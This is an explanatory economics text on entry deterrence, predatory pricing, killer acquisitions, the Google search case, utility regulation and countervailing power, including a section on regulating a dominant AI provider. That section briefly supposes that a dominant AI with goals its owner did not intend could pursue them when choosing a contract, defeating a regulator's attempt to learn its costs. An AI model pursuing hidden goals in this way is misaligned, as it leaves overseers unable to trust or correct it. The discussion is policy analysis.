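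In another equilibrium, the chain plans to fight every entrant and nobody enters. The plan costs nothing if nobody enters, but if somebody did, the chain would have to give up 711 for no benefit, so game theorists call the threat not credible. Selten thought that deterrence would work in practice, which is why he called the result a paradox. Trockel (1986) considers the credibility of threats the crucial point in the debate over whether a monopolist can deter entrants.

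### Capacity the incumbent cannot take back

An incumbent can make a threat credible by changing its own options before the entrant decides whether to enter. Spence (1977) argued in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* that production capacity does this well because it is irreversible.

Suppose the incumbent in a single town can commit to selling 60 units whether or not a rival enters. An entrant would then do best by selling 10 more, which would bring the price down to 30. It would earn 10 on each unit, or 100 in total, which only just covers its entry cost. It has nothing to gain by entering, so it stays out.

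| | Price | Buyers' gain | Incumbent's profit | Entrant's profit after entry cost | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No possible rival | 60 | 800 | 1,600 | – | 2,400 |
| Incumbent commits to 60 units, rival stays out | 40 | 1,800 | 1,200 | – | 3,000 |
| Incumbent commits to 40 units, rival enters and sells 20 | 40 | 1,800 | 800 | 300 | 2,900 |

The incumbent prefers to exclude the rival because it earns 1,200 that way, compared with 800 if it makes room. Buyers pay 40 either way, and they are 1,000 better off than under a monopolist facing no threat of entry. Total surplus is slightly higher without the rival, because nobody spends 100 on a second shop. So a firm can exclude a rival without harming buyers, at least compared with these alternatives.

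The incumbent's behavior depends on the cost of entry, F. To leave an entrant with no profit, the incumbent must commit to producing 80 − 2√F units. If F is below about 34, this takes so much output that the incumbent earns more by letting the rival in. If F is above 400, the ordinary monopoly output of 40 is enough to keep the rival out. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture calls these cases accommodated and blockaded entry. The incumbent raises its output above the monopoly level to deter entry only when F is between these two values.

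But owning a plant that can make 60 units is a weaker commitment than having to sell 60. In Spence's account, some of the capacity may stand idle until a rival appears. Suppose the unit cost of 20 consists of 10 for capacity and 10 for running it. An incumbent with a 60-unit plant and no rival would make only 45 units and charge 55. Its profit would be 1,425, more than it would earn by selling all 60, and buyers would gain only about 1,010.

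Under Cournot competition, the incumbent would not use its idle capacity if a rival entered. Producing at full capacity would lower the price of everything it sells, so it would cut back to about 33 units. The entrant would sell about 23 and earn 544, far more than its entry cost. Even if the whole unit cost of 20 were sunk in the plant, the incumbent would make only 40 units and the entrant would earn 400. The lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* trace Spence's idle capacity to this kind of empty threat.

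Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, kept the idea that an incumbent can invest to shape what an entrant expects, but counted only capacity that the incumbent would want to use after entry. By that standard, a plant alone cannot keep out the rival with an entry cost of 100 in the example. The incumbent would also need something that removes its choice over how much to produce, such as a process that cannot run below 60 units or contracts that sell the plant's whole output in advance. But Deneckere and Faith (2000), in *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry*, found that if firms compete on price, an incumbent can deter entry and still have idle capacity.

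### Reputation, low prices and deep pockets

Selten's argument assumes that every local firm is certain the chain cares only about profit. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, found that a little doubt can make the chain's threat to fight entrants work. If the local firms think there is a small probability that the chain will fight every entrant, even at a loss, a chain that cares only about profit can gain by acting as if it will.

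A local firm that enters gains 611 if the chain shares the market and loses 100 if the chain fights. It therefore stays out only if it thinks the chance of a fight is above b = 611/711, or about 0.86.

1. In the last town an ordinary chain shares, so the chance of a fight is p. The local firm stays out if p is above b.
2. In the town before that, an ordinary chain sometimes fights to protect its reputation. If it always did so, a fight would prove nothing. It fights just often enough that, after a fight, the next firm puts the chance of a born fighter at b. By Bayes' rule, the total chance of a fight is then p/b, which is above b if p is above b².
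3. Repeating the argument, a firm with n towns left to play, including its own, stays out if p is above bⁿ.

With 20 towns, bⁿ is just under 0.05, so a 5 percent suspicion is enough to keep out the first local firm. With 31 towns, 1 percent is enough. The chain may never have to fight in the early towns, and its reputation fails only near the end, when it has little left to protect. Rosenthal had suggested a different solution in 1981, in which players assign probabilities to each other's later moves and work backward from those, instead of assuming that everyone reasons perfectly.

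Milgrom and Roberts also explained how a low price can discourage entry without any threat. Suppose entry costs 500, and the entrant doesn't know whether the incumbent's unit cost is 20 or zero. The entrant would earn 711 against an incumbent with a cost of 20, but only 400 against one with a cost of zero, so it should enter only if the cost is 20. A monopolist with zero cost would normally charge 50, but one with a cost of 20 could copy that price, losing 100 now to gain 889 later by keeping its monopoly. If there is one later period, the low-cost firm has to charge about 30 to make copying unprofitable. The entrant can then infer the incumbent's cost from its price and makes the same choice it would have made with full information. Meanwhile, the low-cost firm's buyers pay about 30 instead of 50.

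An incumbent might also outlast its rival in a price war. This is expensive, because the larger firm has more sales to lose money on. Suppose that at a price of 10, buyers want 90 units and each firm loses 10 on every unit it sells. If the incumbent supplies 80 units and the entrant 10, the incumbent loses 800 and the entrant loses 100. A lender who understood this would support the entrant until the price war ended. But Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein pointed out in 1990 that lenders often cannot tell a price war from bad management. They therefore protect themselves by cutting off borrowers who do badly, which gives the incumbent a reason to make the entrant do badly.

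### Price wars in oil, sugar and air travel

John McGee used this kind of arithmetic in 1958 to argue that predatory pricing, or selling at a loss to drive out a rival, is usually irrational. He reasoned that the victim could close until prices recovered, and that buying it would be cheaper than fighting it. The standard example of predation was Standard Oil, which the Supreme Court broke up in 1911. McGee read the trial record, about 12,000 pages, and concluded that the company had built its monopoly by buying other refiners, not by driving them out with price wars.

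Many economists and judges came to regard predatory pricing as close to a myth, but James Dalton and Louis Esposito re-examined the Standard Oil trial record in 2007 and found considerable evidence of it. Elizabeth Granitz and Benjamin Klein had proposed in 1996 that Standard Oil's power came mainly from the railroads. They argued that the company policed the railroads' cartel, and in return the railroads charged its rivals more for freight. If so, the price wars mattered less, whether or not they were predatory.

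In claiming that buying rivals is cheaper than fighting them, McGee also overlooked that a price war can lower the purchase price. Malcolm Burns found in 1986 that the American Tobacco Company's price wars reduced what it paid for rivals, including those that sold without a fight.

Sugar refining offers a cleaner test because its marginal cost is easy to work out. A pound of refined sugar takes about 1.075 pounds of raw sugar, which had a published price, plus a small and steady refining cost. David Genesove and Wallace Mullin studied the American sugar trust, which formed in 1887 with about 80 percent of the industry's capacity. Two large rivals entered during the period, and a price war followed each entry. Genesove and Mullin compared actual prices with marginal cost, and actual margins with those they would expect under ordinary competition, and concluded that both wars were predatory.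 The first ended in 1892, when the trust bought the entrant, Claus Spreckels's Philadelphia refinery, along with other rivals, and its share rose to about 95 percent. The second entrant, the coffee company Arbuckle Brothers, stayed in the sugar business despite the price war.

Goolsbee and Syverson's study of Southwest Airlines finds a milder response. More than half of Southwest's total effect on incumbents' fares on a route came after it began serving the airports at both ends but before it flew between them. Fares didn't fall on routes from competing airports in the same cities, so a general drop in local costs or demand probably doesn't explain the cuts. Goolsbee and Syverson call the evidence on motive mixed. The incumbents may have hoped to keep Southwest out, or they may have expected it to come and wanted to secure their customers' loyalty first, but passengers benefited in either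 case.

### Buying a rival before it competes

An acquisition gives buyers no such benefit. In a single town of the running example, the local firm expects to earn 611 by entering, and its entry would reduce the incumbent's profit by 889. If the incumbent acquires the firm for, say, 750 and closes it, both owners are better off than they would be under competition. Both can gain because a monopolist earns 1,600, while two Cournot firms together earn only 1,422 before the entry cost. Buyers lose the 622 that entry would have brought them.

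Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma named such deals killer acquisitions, and in 2021 they published a study of more than 16,000 drug projects. They counted an acquired project as a potential competitor to one of the buyer's own drugs if both targeted the same disease area and acted on the body in the same way. Development of these projects was about 23 percent less likely to continue than development of other acquired projects.

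Buyers were especially likely to drop projects that overlapped with their own when they had few competitors or a patent with many years left, which is when a new rival would cost them most. These deals were also unusually common just below the size at which companies must notify the antitrust authorities. Both patterns suggest that some buyers were trying to prevent competition, not just avoid duplicate work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions, each of which may have deprived patients of a competing drug.

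A ban on dominant firms buying startups could discourage some founders, who start companies in the hope of selling them. Authorities often approve a merger on the grounds that new firms have entered the market before and could do so again. Das Varma and DeStefano (2022), in *Entry Deterrence, Concentration, and Merger Policy*, warn that a merger can itself raise barriers to entry, so past entry may not predict entry after the merger.

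### Legal tests for predation

Courts have to distinguish predation from ordinary price cuts, which competition is supposed to produce. In 1975 the law professors Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner proposed treating a price as predatory if it is below marginal cost. Since marginal cost is hard to observe, they suggested using average variable cost instead, which is the cost per unit of inputs that vary with output. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the US Supreme Court required plaintiffs to prove both that the price was below an appropriate measure of cost and that the firm had a realistic prospect of recoupment, meaning that it could later raise prices enough to recover its losses.

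Plaintiffs have rarely met this test. American Airlines responded to small carriers at its Dallas hub by cutting fares and adding flights, then restored its old fares once they had left. A federal appeals court rejected the government's case in 2003 because the government had not shown that American priced below a valid measure of cost. European law is stricter on dominant firms. A price below average variable cost counts as predatory, and so does a price between that and average total cost if the firm was trying to eliminate a competitor. Neither case requires proof of recoupment.

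One criticism of the American test follows from the chain-store model. A chain can recover its losses from a price war in one town through profits in its other nineteen, and a court that looks for recoupment only in the first town will miss those profits.

Another gap in the cost rule is that an incumbent can drive out a higher-cost entrant without pricing below its own cost. Suppose the incumbent's unit cost is 20 and the entrant's is 30. The entrant comes in when the incumbent charges 60, the incumbent cuts its price to 29, the entrant leaves, and the price returns to 60. Aaron Edlin proposed in 2002 that a dominant firm should not be allowed to make deep price cuts for 12 to 18 months after a rival enters. In the example, the incumbent would have to charge close to 30 from the start to keep the rival out. Einer Elhauge replied that such a rule would protect inefficient entrants and deny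 buyers a lower price that is available now. The best argument for the cautious American test is that a court can see a price cut today but has to guess at the higher price that might follow.

The law is even more lenient about adding capacity. In 1980 the Federal Trade Commission dismissed a complaint that DuPont had expanded its production of a white pigment to discourage rivals, because it considered the expansion a reasonable use of DuPont's lower costs.

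### The Google search case in late 2026

A cost test is of little use when the product is free, as web search is. The US government's case against Google, filed in 2020, is about contracts instead. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), by 2021 Google was paying $26.3 billion a year to browser companies, phone makers and wireless carriers to be the exclusive default search engine on their products. This was almost four times its other search costs combined. About half of American searches went through these defaults, which users can change but rarely do.

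Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had used the contracts to illegally maintain a monopoly. The brief is one party's account, but the findings it cites are Mehta's. A search engine improves by learning from its users, and the contracts kept most users away from rivals. Google trained one of its ranking signals on 13 months of user data, and Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect as much. Mehta also found that the payments to Apple, $20 billion in 2022, discouraged Apple from building its own search engine. In a filing quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026), Google replies that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws".

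Mehta's remedy prohibits exclusive contracts. It also requires Google to share some data with qualified competitors and to supply them with search results and ads for five years. Companies that make generative AI can qualify if they plan to compete in search. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He also let Google keep paying for default placement, partly because a ban might hurt the companies that receive the money.

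The government is appealing against that last decision, and the running example shows why it matters. The incumbent would pay up to 889 for a shop's exclusive business, while the entrant could offer at most 611. Buyers would lose 622 from the deal, so they and the entrant together could outbid the incumbent, but thousands of separate buyers have no practical way to join the bidding. Removing the word "exclusive" from the contract doesn't change these amounts. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *US v. Google Amicus Brief* likewise argues that Google's monopoly profits let it outbid any entrant, including AI companies. The brief would let Google pay for default placement on no more than half of the devices in each of a partner's product lines.

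The remedies took effect on February 3, 2026, but as of May Google had not yet had to share any data because a technical committee still had to settle the terms, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). In its own appeal, Google disputes the court's definition of the search market, its ruling on the contracts with browser companies, and the orders to share data and supply search results. Google does not dispute that its contracts with phone makers and wireless carriers were anticompetitive, according to the government's brief. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, but the court had not scheduled one when the government filed its brief on October 21. American enforcers have so far failed in all three of their attempts to break up large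 technology companies, by Law360's count in *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Mehta has said he would reconsider a ban on payments if his other remedies don't substantially restore competition.

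## How natural monopolies are regulated, and what would carry over to a dominant AI

The court in the Google case is trying to make room for rivals. Doing that would be wasteful for water pipes or local power lines, because a second network would cost a great deal and carry little that the first could not. American antitrust law also does not forbid a firm from simply having a monopoly, as Joskow (2005) points out in *Regulation of Natural Monopolies*. Since the late nineteenth century, American governments have therefore often let one firm keep the market for such a service and regulated its prices.

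### When one firm is cheapest

Economists define a natural monopoly by its costs, which they call subadditive. If C(q) is the cost of making q units, this means that

C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … + C(qₖ)

for every way of splitting the total Q. With a yearly fixed cost of 700 and a cost of 20 per unit, one firm can make 70 units for 2,100, while two firms would need 2,800.

In this example the cost per unit keeps falling as output grows, which is sufficient for a natural monopoly but not necessary. Joskow uses the cost function C = 1 + q², for which the cost per unit is lowest at q = 1 and rises after that. If buyers want 1.2 units, one firm can make them for 2.44, while two firms making 0.6 each would spend 2.72 in total. Two firms become cheaper only when buyers want more than √2 units, or about 1.41. Growing demand can therefore end a natural monopoly without any change in technology. New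 technology can also end one. American railroads lost much of their cost advantage when trucks arrived in the 1920s, but Congress kept most controls on railroad rates until 1980.

A regulator can therefore set the price at 20 and subsidize the firm's loss of 700, or set it at the break-even price of 30 and accept the loss of 50 in surplus. The taxes that fund a subsidy discourage some work and trade. If this harm exceeds about 7 cents per dollar raised, the subsidy does more harm than the break-even price, and economists usually estimate it to be well above that. If each buyer takes many units, a fixed connection fee can cover the firm's loss instead, as long as it doesn't drive buyers away.

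These calculations assume that the regulator knows the firm's costs. In practice the firm knows them much better, and most of the theory of regulation is about how to cope with that.

### Controlling the rate of return

American regulators have traditionally examined a utility's accounts and set prices to cover its operating costs plus a fair return on its capital. To do this well, they need to know those costs, the value of the capital and the return investors require. They usually allow slightly more than their estimate of the required return, because a utility that cannot pay its investors cannot raise money.

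*Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (Averch and Johnson, 1962) showed that a firm does not produce at the lowest cost when regulators limit its profit per dollar of capital, because it may earn more in total by using more capital.

Suppose the 700 in the example is the yearly cost of equipment worth 7,000, on which investors require 10 percent. An unregulated monopolist charges 60 and has 1,600 left after running costs, a return of about 23 percent. A regulator who caps the return at 12 percent expects the price to fall to about 32. But the firm can also comply by buying equipment it doesn't need. If it owns equipment worth 13,333, the same 1,600 is a 12 percent return, and it can still charge 60. It wastes 633 a year on the extra equipment but keeps a profit of 267, compared with the 140 it would have kept with only the equipment it needed.

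| Allowed return | Value of equipment the firm buys | Yearly waste | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% (no real limit) | 7,000 | 0 | 900 |
| 15% | 10,667 | 367 | 533 |
| 12% | 13,333 | 633 | 267 |
| 11% | 14,545 | 755 | 145 |

The lecture notes *The Averch-Johnson Effect* explain why the waste grows as the allowed return falls toward the cost of capital. A tighter limit means the firm needs more equipment to justify the same revenue. When the limit equals the cost of capital, here 10 percent, the firm earns no profit above that cost whatever it does, so it has no reason to avoid waste.

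Buyers pay 60 in every row, so the regulation does nothing for them and makes society worse off. The example is extreme because the extra equipment is useless and nobody inspects it. In Averch and Johnson's main model, the firm replaces workers with machines beyond the point where this saves money, but the extra capital still produces something. Regulators can also audit investments. They are slow to revise prices too, which gives the firm a reason to cut costs, because it keeps the savings until the next revision.

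Averch and Johnson found another distortion. The firm has a reason to expand into other regulated markets even at a loss, because the capital it uses there adds to the total on which regulators let it earn a return. By expanding, it may drive out rivals with lower costs.

The lecture notes call the evidence for excess capital broadly suggestive but hard to interpret, because power plants differ so much. A 2015 study by Steve Cicala addresses this problem by comparing similar American power plants after some states had ended this kind of regulation. The deregulated plants cut what they paid for coal by about 12 percent relative to those that stayed regulated, and they tended to choose less capital-intensive ways of reducing sulfur emissions. Their gas costs did not fall. Regulators can look up the public market price of gas, but plants often buy coal under private contracts, so the waste was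 in the fuel whose cost was harder to check.

### Auctioning the right to serve

In 1968 Harold Demsetz questioned why regulators should have to study costs. Firms could instead bid for the right to serve the market, and the one that promised the lowest price would win. In the example, equally efficient bidders would bring the price down to 30, even though only the winner would build anything. The Victorian reformer Edwin Chadwick had already proposed this as competition "for the field". According to a World Bank note, governments then don't have to calculate price caps, but they still bear the costs of running the auction and preventing cheating on the contract.

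Williamson (1976), in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies*, replied that the difficulties begin after a firm wins the bidding. A fifteen-year contract cannot cover everything that might happen, so the winner can bid 30, install its equipment and then report that costs have risen. If the city refuses to pay more, it has to find another firm and put up with the interruption. When the contract ends, the incumbent has the equipment and the experience. Newcomers who expect to lose have little reason to prepare a bid, and a lone bidder can ask for 60. The city could require the incumbent to hand over its equipment to the next winner, but it would then have to value the equipment, which would again mean studying the firm's accounts.

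Williamson's main case was cable television in Oakland, California. The winning company had offered basic service for $1.70 a month. It fell behind schedule and asked for easier terms, and the city largely agreed. Auctions work better for services such as garbage collection, where the city can describe what it wants and another firm can bring its own trucks.

### Price caps

When Britain privatized its telephone company in 1984, it capped the company's prices instead. Under this approach, the regulator sets a maximum price for several years, which typically rises with inflation minus a few percent for expected savings. The firm keeps anything it saves beyond that. Suppose the cap is 30 and the firm cuts its unit cost from 20 to 15. It earns an extra 350 a year until the next review, when the regulator can lower the cap to about 24 and pass the saving on to buyers.

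The regulator now has to forecast how far costs can fall. If the firm finds no savings, it loses 61 a year under a cap of 29 and makes a profit of 500 under a cap of 40. The firm may also delay cutting costs if it expects each saving to lower its next cap. And it can save money by reducing quality.

In a 2002 study of local telephone companies in US states from 1986 to 1999, Chunrong Ai and David Sappington compared price caps with rate-of-return regulation. Companies under price caps modernized their networks more, but their costs were lower only where they faced enough local competition. Residential prices, profits and total investment did not differ systematically between the two systems.

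The worry about quality also has some support. Anna Ter-Martirosyan and John Kwoka found in 2010 that power cuts lasted longer under price caps and similar schemes, but that explicit standards for service quality offset the effect. Regulators could set such standards because the length of a power cut is easy to measure.

### Letting the firm choose its contract

In 1982 David Baron and Roger Myerson worked out what a regulator should do if only the firm knows its costs. Suppose the unit cost is equally likely to be 20 or 30. The regulator could ask the firm, set the price at whatever cost it reports, and pay it 700 for the fixed cost. But a firm with a cost of 20 would then report 30, sell 70 units and make a profit of 700. The regulator does better to offer a choice between two contracts:

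- a price of 20 and a payment of 1,300
- a price of 40 and a payment of 100

A firm with a cost of 30 would lose 200 at the price of 20 and break even at the price of 40, so it chooses 40. A firm with a cost of 20 makes 600 either way, so a small bonus is enough to make it choose 20. The firm's choice then reveals its cost.

To get this information, the regulator lets the low-cost firm keep 600 and sets the high-cost firm's price at 40, though its units cost 30 to make. The higher price reduces the number of units on which a low-cost firm could profit by lying. For a regulator who cares only about buyers and taxpayers, 40 is the right price.

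Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole extended the idea in 1986 to a regulator who can see the firm's total costs but cannot tell effort from luck. Their menu ranges from contracts that let the firm keep all its savings to contracts that reimburse most of its costs. More efficient firms choose to keep their savings. Britain's energy regulator offered electricity distributors a menu of this kind in 2004. To design one, the regulator must still know which costs are possible and how likely each is. It must also not cut the payment once the firm has revealed that its costs are low. As with every instrument here, the menu works only if the firm has not won over the regulator.

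### Treating an AI provider like a utility

As in the example, an AI developer spends heavily to train a model and then little to answer each additional question. Economists and lawyers disagree about whether this makes AI a natural monopoly, but a government could try these instruments on any AI company that became dominant.

The fullest proposal is Narechania and Sitaraman's *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They worry most about companies that operate at several levels of the industry, from chips and cloud computing to models and applications, and can favor their own products at each. They would consider barring cloud companies from owning businesses that depend on their cloud, much as a 1906 law stopped American railroads from carrying most goods in which they had a stake. Alternatively, a company could keep those businesses if it served all customers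 on the same published terms, in some cases at prices set by a regulator. They prefer the ban because a regulator can check what a company owns more easily than how it treats each customer.

They also suggest a public option, such as a government-run cloud service that competes with private ones. This would limit what private companies could charge, and the government would learn something about their costs by running its own service.

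A more recent proposal concerns inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) argues that a dominant provider can, without raising its prices, harm companies that build products on its model by giving them slower responses, lower usage limits or later access to new features than its own products get. This is hard for outsiders to detect, and the provider can blame safety or a shortage of computers.

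Besanson and Celani would therefore require equal service quality, fair terms for similar customers, and records of how the model chooses between its owner's services and other companies'. These duties would apply only if customers could not easily switch, the provider competed with them, and it was able to favor its own products. Auditors would send the same kinds of requests through the provider's own products and through its customers' access to the model. They might flag a difference in refusals or in the delay on the slowest responses if it stayed above 15 percent for a week without explanation. They would not need users' data or the model itself.

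Such an audit avoids the hardest question in utility regulation, which is what the right price or quality is. The regulator only compares how the provider treats others with how it treats itself. But a provider that overcharged everybody equally, or gave everybody the same poor model, would pass.

### The objection from innovation

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that controlling prices and quality would be a disaster for AI. A regulator who sets quality standards, or who asks for bids to meet a specification, must know what the product should be. Even leading researchers disagree about how to improve AI, so they would let many companies make large bets and accept that most will fail. They think the discoveries would be well worth some duplicated spending, and that temporary profits reward the companies that make them. For now, they advise doing nothing,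 even if AI turns out to be a natural monopoly. They also doubt that a public option would add much to an industry that already attracts so much private money, though they would support a public project with a goal that the market neglects.

Their evidence comes from an industry in which several companies compete at the frontier and others match each advance within months. That competition keeps prices down and pushes companies to improve, and a dominant AI would face little of it. The objection is therefore weaker for a dominant AI, which is where people would most want regulation. It still applies in part, because a price ceiling would reduce what the dominant company could earn from a better model.

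The objection also applies much less to separation and equal-treatment rules, which leave prices and product design to the companies. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that such rules helped innovation on the internet by preventing carriers from favoring their own applications. They add that if a government waits, the industry may become too powerful to regulate.

Promoting price competition has a similar risk. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models two companies that pay to adapt a large AI model for a particular use, such as legal advice. In this model, policies that increase price competition help buyers only if computing or preparing data is expensive. Otherwise, the lower prices leave the companies with too little reason to invest in quality. Policies that increase competition on quality always help buyers.

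### Where the comparison with utilities breaks down

The comparison works best if the dominant AI is a product of an identifiable company. A government can then examine the company's accounts, inspect its data centers, and order it to change or stop its service. A government can replace the managers of a failing water company and keep the pipes. It could take over a trained model and its computers in the same way, although the people who know how to improve the model might leave. A government's threat to stop the service becomes less credible as more people depend on it, but this is also true of electricity.

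Quality would be a much bigger problem for AI than for electricity. A kilowatt-hour is the same whoever supplies it, but a company could comply with a price cap on AI by quietly serving a smaller model under the same name. Buyers might not notice for some time, since they cannot easily tell how often a model's answers are wrong. Rate-of-return regulation would instead reward the company for buying more chips than it needed, and an auditor would struggle to show that a particular training run had been unnecessary.

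The product also changes too quickly for the usual timetable. Goldstein and Salib report that in 2025 OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (word fragments) for its best public model, and about eight months later charged $1.25 for a more capable one. A five-year cap that started at $10 and fell by 5 percent a year would have had no effect. A cap based on a forecast of such rapid progress could bankrupt the company if progress slowed. Long contracts would not solve the problem either, because Williamson's objection to them is strongest when nobody can describe the product in advance.

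The overseer of a dominant AI would also know less than the regulator of a natural monopoly. In Baron and Myerson's problem, the regulator lacks only one number, the firm's cost, and even that gap is expensive. If the highest plausible unit cost were 40 instead of 30, a low-cost firm could make 1,200 instead of 700 by overstating its cost to a trusting regulator. With AI, the overseer might not know the range of possible costs or be able to judge the work it was paying for. It could use other AI systems to help, but if they came from the company it was regulating, the overseer would again have to trust the company.

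A menu of contracts also works only if the regulator can predict that a firm will choose whichever contract earns it more. If the dominant AI made the choice itself and had goals its owner did not intend, the regulator could infer little about its costs from that choice.

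## Whether a few powerful parties can check one another

If a regulator knows too little to control a dominant firm, another powerful firm might restrain that firm out of self-interest. In 1952 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that this had become the main check on large American companies. He called it countervailing power, meaning market power on one side of a market that restrains power on the other.

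### Galbraith's thesis and Stigler's objection

In standard theory, competing sellers protect buyers from high prices by offering lower ones. Galbraith thought this protection had weakened wherever a few large firms had learned not to undercut each other. But he also thought these firms' profits gave their customers, suppliers and workers a reason to organize and demand a share, so he expected power on one side of a market to produce power on the other.

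The chapter reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (Galbraith, 2001) gives several examples. American steelworkers still worked a 72-hour week in the early 1920s, and later built one of the country's strongest unions. Farm workers mostly had no union, because small farms had little power over them and no monopoly profit to share. The exception was California, where farms were large. Grocery chains and Sears got lower prices from manufacturers by threatening to order elsewhere or make the goods themselves. The thousands of house builders competed hard, but each bought too little material from powerful suppliers to do the same, so Galbraith doubted that more competition among builders would make houses much cheaper.

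He also described where countervailing power fails. Car and oil companies avoided strong retailers by controlling their own distribution. When demand is very high, a seller can ignore a large customer's threats because others are waiting to buy.

George Stigler objected in 1954 that a strong buyer and a strong seller may share the monopoly profit and leave the public nothing. Galbraith had partly conceded this when he wrote that successful unions could "share in the fruits of the corporation's market power". He argued that shoppers benefit from large retailers because anyone can open a shop, so a chain that keeps its prices high will lose customers. This argument relies on competition between retailers, the kind of restraint he thought countervailing power had largely replaced.

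### A powerful retailer in the running example

Suppose the producer in the running example sells through retailers, whose only cost is the wholesale price. If there is only one retailer and it must accept the producer's wholesale price, both firms add a monopoly markup. A retailer that pays w per unit earns the most by selling (100 − w)/2 units. The producer's profit is therefore (w − 20)(100 − w)/2, which is largest at w = 60. The retailer then sells 20 units at 80 each.

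| | Wholesale price | Shop price | Shoppers' gain | Producer's profit | Retailers' profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One retailer without bargaining power | 60 | 80 | 200 | 800 | 400 |
| One retailer that forces the wholesale price down to cost | 20 | 60 | 800 | 0 | 1,600 |
| Many competing retailers without bargaining power | 60 | 60 | 800 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Two or more competing retailers that all pay cost | 20 | 20 | 3,200 | 0 | 0 |

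A strong monopoly retailer helps shoppers more than a weak one because it removes one of the two markups, but it still charges 60, the ordinary monopoly price. Shoppers would do equally well with many weak retailers, and the only difference is who gets the 1,600.

The producer and a single retailer can also reach the price of 60 by agreement. The producer could sell at 20 per unit and charge a fixed fee, and the two would then divide 1,600 instead of the 1,200 they earn with two markups. Stigler worried about this outcome. However they divide the money, neither has any reason to let the shop price fall below 60.

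For the price to fall further, at least two retailers with low wholesale prices have to compete for the same shoppers. If a single chain pays 20 while every other shop pays 60, the chain can charge just under 60 and keep almost all of the 1,600. A second chain that also pays 20 would start the price war that Bertrand described.

### Do fewer retailers mean lower prices?

Retailers often gain bargaining power by merging, but this also reduces the competition between them. If retailers compete as in Cournot's model and the wholesale price is 60, the shop price is 68 with four retailers and about 73 with two. If mergers reduced the four retailers to two, the wholesale price would have to fall below 52 for shoppers to pay less than they did before.

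*Countervailing Power Revisited* (Thomas von Ungern-Sternberg, 1996) models retailers bargaining over the wholesale price. Under Cournot competition, fewer retailers always mean higher shop prices, because the larger retail markup outweighs the better wholesale terms, but if retailers compete perfectly, fewer of them mean lower prices. *Countervailing power and consumer prices* (Paul Dobson and Michael Waterson, 1997) found that prices fall only if shoppers regard the retailers as very close substitutes. Even then the gain may not last, because the supplier can protect its profits by refusing to supply some of the retailers.

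Chen (2003), in *Dominant Retailers and the Countervailing-Power Hypothesis*, examined a dominant retailer surrounded by many small ones. Shop prices can fall when the dominant retailer gains bargaining power, but the benefit to consumers depends crucially on the small shops. Total surplus can still fall because retailing may become less efficient.

*Downstream Competition and the Effects of Buyer Power* (Chen and Ding, 2013) shows that shoppers can benefit from a retailer's bargaining power without competition among retailers, which all three studies above seem to make a condition. Chen and Ding changed one retailer's bargaining power while keeping the number of retailers fixed. They found that more power lowers shop prices even if that retailer is a monopolist, and that the effect is largest in that case. In the running example with Cournot competition, cutting one retailer's wholesale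 price by 10 lowers the shop price by 5 if it has no rivals, but by only 1 if it is one of nine. Their model suits a chain whose bargaining power comes from operating in many towns rather than from absorbing its local rivals.

These results are consistent once we account for how the retailer gained its power. A retailer that becomes a better bargainer without removing a competitor helps shoppers, though a monopolist will never set the price below 60, while one that gains power by buying competitors usually harms them. The American Antitrust Institute (2020), a research and advocacy group, calls using countervailing power to address concentration "a cure worse than the disease" and has opposed proposals to do so.

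### Why large buyers get discounts

Large buyers do not always get better terms. *Countervailing Power* (Snyder 2008) reviews theories of when they should. Some large buyers are cheaper to supply, for example because they take delivery at one warehouse. Others can credibly threaten to make the product themselves.

Merging can also help buyers by changing how much their deal adds to the total surplus. Say a supplier can create a surplus of 100 by serving one buyer but only 160 by serving two, because its unit costs rise as it produces more. If the buyers bargain separately, each adds 60 to what the supplier could achieve with the other, and gets 30 if it splits that equally with the supplier. If they merge, their joint deal adds the whole 160 and they get 80, or 40 each. If unit costs fell with output, a second buyer would add more than the first, and merging would weaken the buyers' position.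 In an experiment by Hans-Theo Normann and colleagues, large buyers received discounts only when each additional sale added less surplus than the last, which supports this theory.

Large buyers' discounts also depend on competition between suppliers. If suppliers are colluding, a very large order strongly tempts each of them to undercut the others, so they have to offer the large buyer a lower price to keep the collusion going. Snyder reports that studies of wholesale drugs and hospital services found that large buyers got discounts where suppliers competed but none from a monopoly supplier. This is a serious problem for Galbraith's thesis, because buyers most need another form of protection when they face a monopoly.

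### Hospitals and insurers

In American health care, powerful insurers and hospitals negotiate prices with each other, and an insurer can threaten to leave a hospital out of the network its members may use. Gowrisankaran, Nevo and Town (2015), in *Mergers when prices are negotiated*, estimated a model of this bargaining and found that insurers restrain hospital prices significantly.

An insurer's bargaining power over hospitals depends partly on whether patients are willing to switch to cheaper ones. A patient who pays 2 percent of the bill saves only $200 by choosing a hospital that charges $10,000 less, but one who pays 20 percent saves $2,000. Gowrisankaran and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in the share patients pay would cut hospital prices by 16 percent. However, paying a larger share also exposes patients to larger bills.

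The same model predicts that a proposed hospital acquisition in Northern Virginia, which the Federal Trade Commission challenged, would have raised prices significantly, and that insurers could not have offset the loss of a competing hospital. Making the merged hospitals bargain separately would not have solved the problem, presumably because an owner loses less when patients turned away from one of its hospitals go to another it owns.

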